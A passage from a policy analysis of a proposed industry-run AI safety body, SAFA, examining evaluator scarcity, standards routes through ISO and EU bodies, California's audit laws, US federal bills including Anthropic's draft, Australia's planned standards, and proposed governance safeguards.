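Few people can test a frontier model properly, and they need the developer to give them access. The Council on Foreign Relations paper, whose authors include two former advisers to US agencies on AI, points out that developers now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time, and that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. A body run by the developers could offer evaluators steady work, good pay and access to models, which would be hard for a multistakeholder body to match.

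As a hypothetical example, if ten teams can each complete six evaluations a year and SAFA's members book 50 of those 60, ten are left for everyone else. A government institute and a multistakeholder body that together need 25 would have to drop 15, even if all ten teams admired their work. The teams would also learn SAFA's procedures and might start using them for other clients, because maintaining two sets of tests costs more than maintaining one.

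Government testing might suffer first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. If SAFA hired those staff away, more models could be released before CAISI had finished evaluating them.

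Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns against letting the AI companies "form a safety cartel". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he accepts that many of their safety concerns are sincere but thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open models are only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. A developer with cheap competitors that close behind has a reason to favor rules that are expensive to meet. Von Thun prefers the EU's AI Act, which the article says involved people beyond the industry's biggest companies.

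SAFA would not control all the information, though. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face, so at least one public regulator has its own source. The industry is also divided. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). According to an account relayed by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House's plan stalled because Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly opposed it. By the same account, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be part of SAFA's first evaluations, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough.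 SAFA cannot speak for the whole industry as long as they stay out.

SAFA may also matter very little. 李 mentions a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that such bodies solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them just to respond to public worry. If SAFA published a few guides and tested nothing, evaluators would still be free to work for anyone.

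### From an industry draft to an open standard

The Council on Foreign Relations paper argues against letting AI companies pay for the rules that govern them, but says industry "can fund and staff most of what is missing". It calls for the companies to pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body like MLCommons, so that results from different evaluators are comparable. A multistakeholder body could use these tools instead of building its own.

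SAFA could pass on texts as well as tools. If it wrote a form for reporting safety incidents, a task group in NIST's consortium could turn the form into a "zero draft", which SC 42 could then debate and amend. Civil society would have only its usual modest influence there, but the committee would start from a form that developers had already tried. Expert groundwork like this often precedes a new international standard, as BSA (2026), an association of software companies, wrote to a California senator.

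An industry standard complements a multistakeholder one only if the open body keeps its power to decide. Suppose SAFA's form covers only successful break-ins and SC 42 extends it to failed ones. If developers adopt the longer form, the industry draft has saved the committee some work. If they keep using the original, the committee's vote has changed nothing, much as W3C's approval of a text meant little once browser makers ignored it. An ISO standard incorporated the Greenhouse Gas Protocol with little change, but an environmental organisation had helped to write the protocol. No report mentions a comparable partner at SAFA.

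Time is another difficulty, because an international committee usually needs years to finish a standard. The ISO route therefore suits incident forms, record-keeping and rules on auditors' independence, which change slowly. The Council paper warns that AI benchmarks "saturate", meaning that models soon score so highly that the test no longer separates them. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities would probably be out of date before the countries voted. SAFA would therefore be more likely to keep these thresholds, the part in which the public has the largest stake, out of the ISO process.

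### Which private bodies the law would recognise

A voluntary standard gains force when a law refers to it or a court treats it as evidence. The laws and proposals below differ in whose standards they would recognise.

| Law or proposal | Status, early December 2026 | Whose standards or audits it recognises | Possible use of SAFA's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Harmonised standards from the European standards organisations | Only if one of them adopts it |
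| California's SB 813 | Signed, takes effect in January | Auditors that the state designates and standards identified with the help of working groups | As an identified standard |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed, registration compulsory from 2029 | Registered auditors whose procedures cite bodies such as ISO and NIST | As a further reference |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the US House, under revision | Assessors that the Commerce Department licenses | As a method for assessors, unless Commerce writes its own |
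| Anthropic's draft bill | Sent to some congressional offices, under revision | Evaluators registered with Commerce | As the main yardstick, since Commerce could write few rules |
| Australian AI Standards | Announced, no draft text | No private body named | Unknown |

The EU's route is the most formal. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, their counterpart for telecommunications, can write harmonised standards. To become one, SAFA's text would have to pass through one of their committees, such as JTC 21. European law in effect pushes an industry standard towards complementing the open bodies.

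### How California's bill lost its commission

California nearly created a multistakeholder standard for AI. An early version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models (CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). In injury lawsuits, the law would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a public commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary standards (EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*). Legislators removed the commission on 24 August. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill.

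The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that a state agency designates for their skill in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The company must not control the IVO's conclusions, so a SAFA run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not qualify to assess its founders.

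An industry standard can enter SAFA's guidelines more easily. The agency has to consider existing standards, including those from AI developers, and its working groups help identify which ones to use. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court weighs the audit with the other evidence, whereas under the early version it would have started by presuming that the developer had been careful.

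BSA objects that the law does not say who formally identifies a standard or by what process. It also expects companies to buy audits defensively once courts take them into account, even if the law says they are voluntary. The vagueness about identification should worry civil society too. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency only has to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate". The agency could therefore identify SAFA's guidelines as a standard without a consumer group or union in the working group.

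AB 1405, the companion law, sets stricter rules for auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may perform the audits companies need to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. No one may help audit anything they were responsible for at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and auditors must keep their reports for ten years. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

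SB 53, a 2025 law, gives industry a third opening. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". If most of the leading developers follow SAFA's guidelines, they can cite them as such practices even if no official has approved them. The timing may also help SAFA, because the agency will be drafting its criteria for IVOs at about the time SAFA hopes to launch. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered the agency to publish those criteria by 1 May 2027.

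### Two bills in Washington and a plan in Canberra

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). According to an opinion newsletter, amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to retain a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the developer's own safety framework, followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

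Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, also relies on outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them directly if the pay did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

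The two bills differ most in who writes the detailed rules. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the power to write rules "very strong in FRONTIER, almost nonexistent in Anthropic's bill". Commerce could tell assessors what to look for under the FRONTIER Act, but evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need criteria from elsewhere. If SAFA existed, its guidelines would be the obvious candidate. Bullock did think Anthropic's draft gave auditors better access to information.

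Both bills would also affect which state rules remain in force. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand on 19 November, but that she has not released the full text. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas.

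On 10 November the Australian government announced mandatory protections that it calls the Australian AI Standards. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new public regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, but the government has not said who counts as independent. If it accepted auditors because SAFA had approved them, an American industry body would decide who may check compliance with Australian law.

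### A weaker case for law

The undermining argument became public with Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could forestall stronger regulation when politicians seemed unusually open to it. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that a voluntary standard could have a similar effect if legislators took it as a sign that the industry was handling the problem.

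Critics' main objection was that the draft would make it too hard to stop a dangerous model. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that only the commerce secretary could request an order, from a single court in Washington, and that each order would lapse after 45 days. He suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court.

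Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that federal law should override state law only in exchange for a national policy that is generally stronger and broader. He also said that some members of Congress hesitate to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation. In his statement, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised a revision that would leave states an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought narrower emergency powers might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly, and Anthropic had seen the government shut off its models in June.

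The record of 2026 only partly supports the fear that voluntary rules delay legislation. California passed its audit laws after years of voluntary pledges by AI companies, and Australia announced its plan less than seven weeks after the first reports about SAFA. In Washington, though, the White House told the companies to find consensus before the government got involved, and executives later endorsed what Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes as a federal vision favouring self-regulation. Congress was already waiting before anyone had reported SAFA's design. By mid-September, none of the 11 House bills that Saxena tracked had reached the floor, and President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. SAFA may give Congress another reason to wait.

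An industry standard could also undermine other rules by requiring less than they do. If SAFA approved an auditor whose staff had joined from the audited company six months earlier, AB 1405 would still bar the auditor from using those people in California to check work they had been responsible for. Elsewhere, insurers and customers might accept SAFA's approval as good enough. Other states might then find it harder to pass a rule as strict as California's, because companies could point to an accepted standard that cost them less.

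### Proposed safeguards

The Council on Foreign Relations proposals were written in July, when the new body was still expected to answer to the SEC. They cover most of the design choices SAFA's founders face, but do not include a way to appeal. The FRONTIER Act adds review of the government's emergency orders and a public check on the market for assessors.

| Design choice | Proposal | Outcome it would make less likely |
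|---|---|---|
| Board | Seats for public-interest groups and allied governments | Undermining, if the seats carry votes |
| Funding | No AI company money for writing specifications, industry money for shared tools | Undermining, and displacement if every evaluator may use the tools |
| Access | Multi-year commitments that include unreleased models | Displacement, if evaluators outside the industry body get equal access |
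| Publication | Public ratings, with some findings confidential to the developer or classified | Undermining |
| Appeal | Administrative and limited court review of emergency orders | Neither directly, unless evaluators and competitors can appeal too |
| Public supervision | Licensing by Commerce and a yearly study of the assessor market | Undermining, and displacement if the study leads to action |

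The funding rule would take the most control away from SAFA's founders. Under the Council proposal, "neutral, non-industry money" would pay for defining what counts as safe and tested, while the companies would pay only for shared infrastructure. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. The proposal suggests pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Developers could then no longer deprive a strict specification of funding, but someone else would have to provide it. Government funding has its own risks. NIST's consortium, for example, changed its aims after an election.

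The paper argues that money and model access should come in the same agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either one. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, but one company's promise can lapse. The safeguard could backfire if developers made these agreements only with SAFA. SAFA's evaluators would then have guaranteed access while everyone else still had to ask, and a multistakeholder body would find it even harder to attract good people.

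The Council authors don't think adding outside members to a board is enough. FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones, but the authors cite concerns that the public members' own interests may shift over time. Publication would help outsiders notice if that happened. The authors propose three levels of disclosure, with ratings for everyone, findings for the developer and details of dangerous capabilities for people with security clearance. They want these levels fixed in advance because officials tend to classify more without a set limit. They would also certify a company's processes and continuing checks instead of a single model at a single point in time, and say openly that early results are provisional.

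The lack of an appeal matters because SAFA would decide which auditors qualify. An evaluator with an unwelcome method could lose most of its clients if SAFA refused to approve it, and a multistakeholder standard that relied on that evaluator would be weakened too. A right to written reasons and an independent review would reduce this risk. A shortage of approved assessors also worries amuse on X, which imagines a market where only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check for such bottlenecks every year.

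### Companies that use AI and groups that want a halt

BSA's members include many companies that build products on frontier models, such as Salesforce, SAP and Workday. BSA wants governments to support international standards from bodies such as ISO. It wrote its letter before the reports about SAFA, so it did not ask for seats there. But these companies have a reason to want seats, because without them they would depend on models tested under rules their suppliers wrote.

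Seats for business users would not necessarily make the rules stricter. In the same letter, BSA called for companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and manage the risks themselves, and said outside audits raised concerns that this approach avoids. A bank that fears attacks through a supplier's model might want tougher tests than a software company that worries about the price. A seat for BSA would not clearly represent customers either, since OpenAI and Microsoft are also members.

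Some civil society groups want frontier AI development halted rather than made subject to conditions. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of "superintelligence". A seat on a standards body is of little use to people with these aims, because a safety standard sets out how companies may proceed. Joining could even do harm by making the standard more credible. Access Now was in a similar position at the Partnership on AI because it wanted a ban on facial recognition.

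If groups that want a moratorium stay away, any seats for public-interest organisations will go to those that accept continued development, and the body could not claim the agreement of civil society as a whole. The groups inside may still benefit from the ones outside, because a developer that takes the demand for a moratorium seriously has more reason to concede an independent audit or a vote on the board. Similarly, companies in Maxwell and colleagues' model restrain themselves more when campaigning is easier. This effect depends on whether developers think a moratorium could happen, and Trump's refusal to slow the industry gives American developers little reason to think so.
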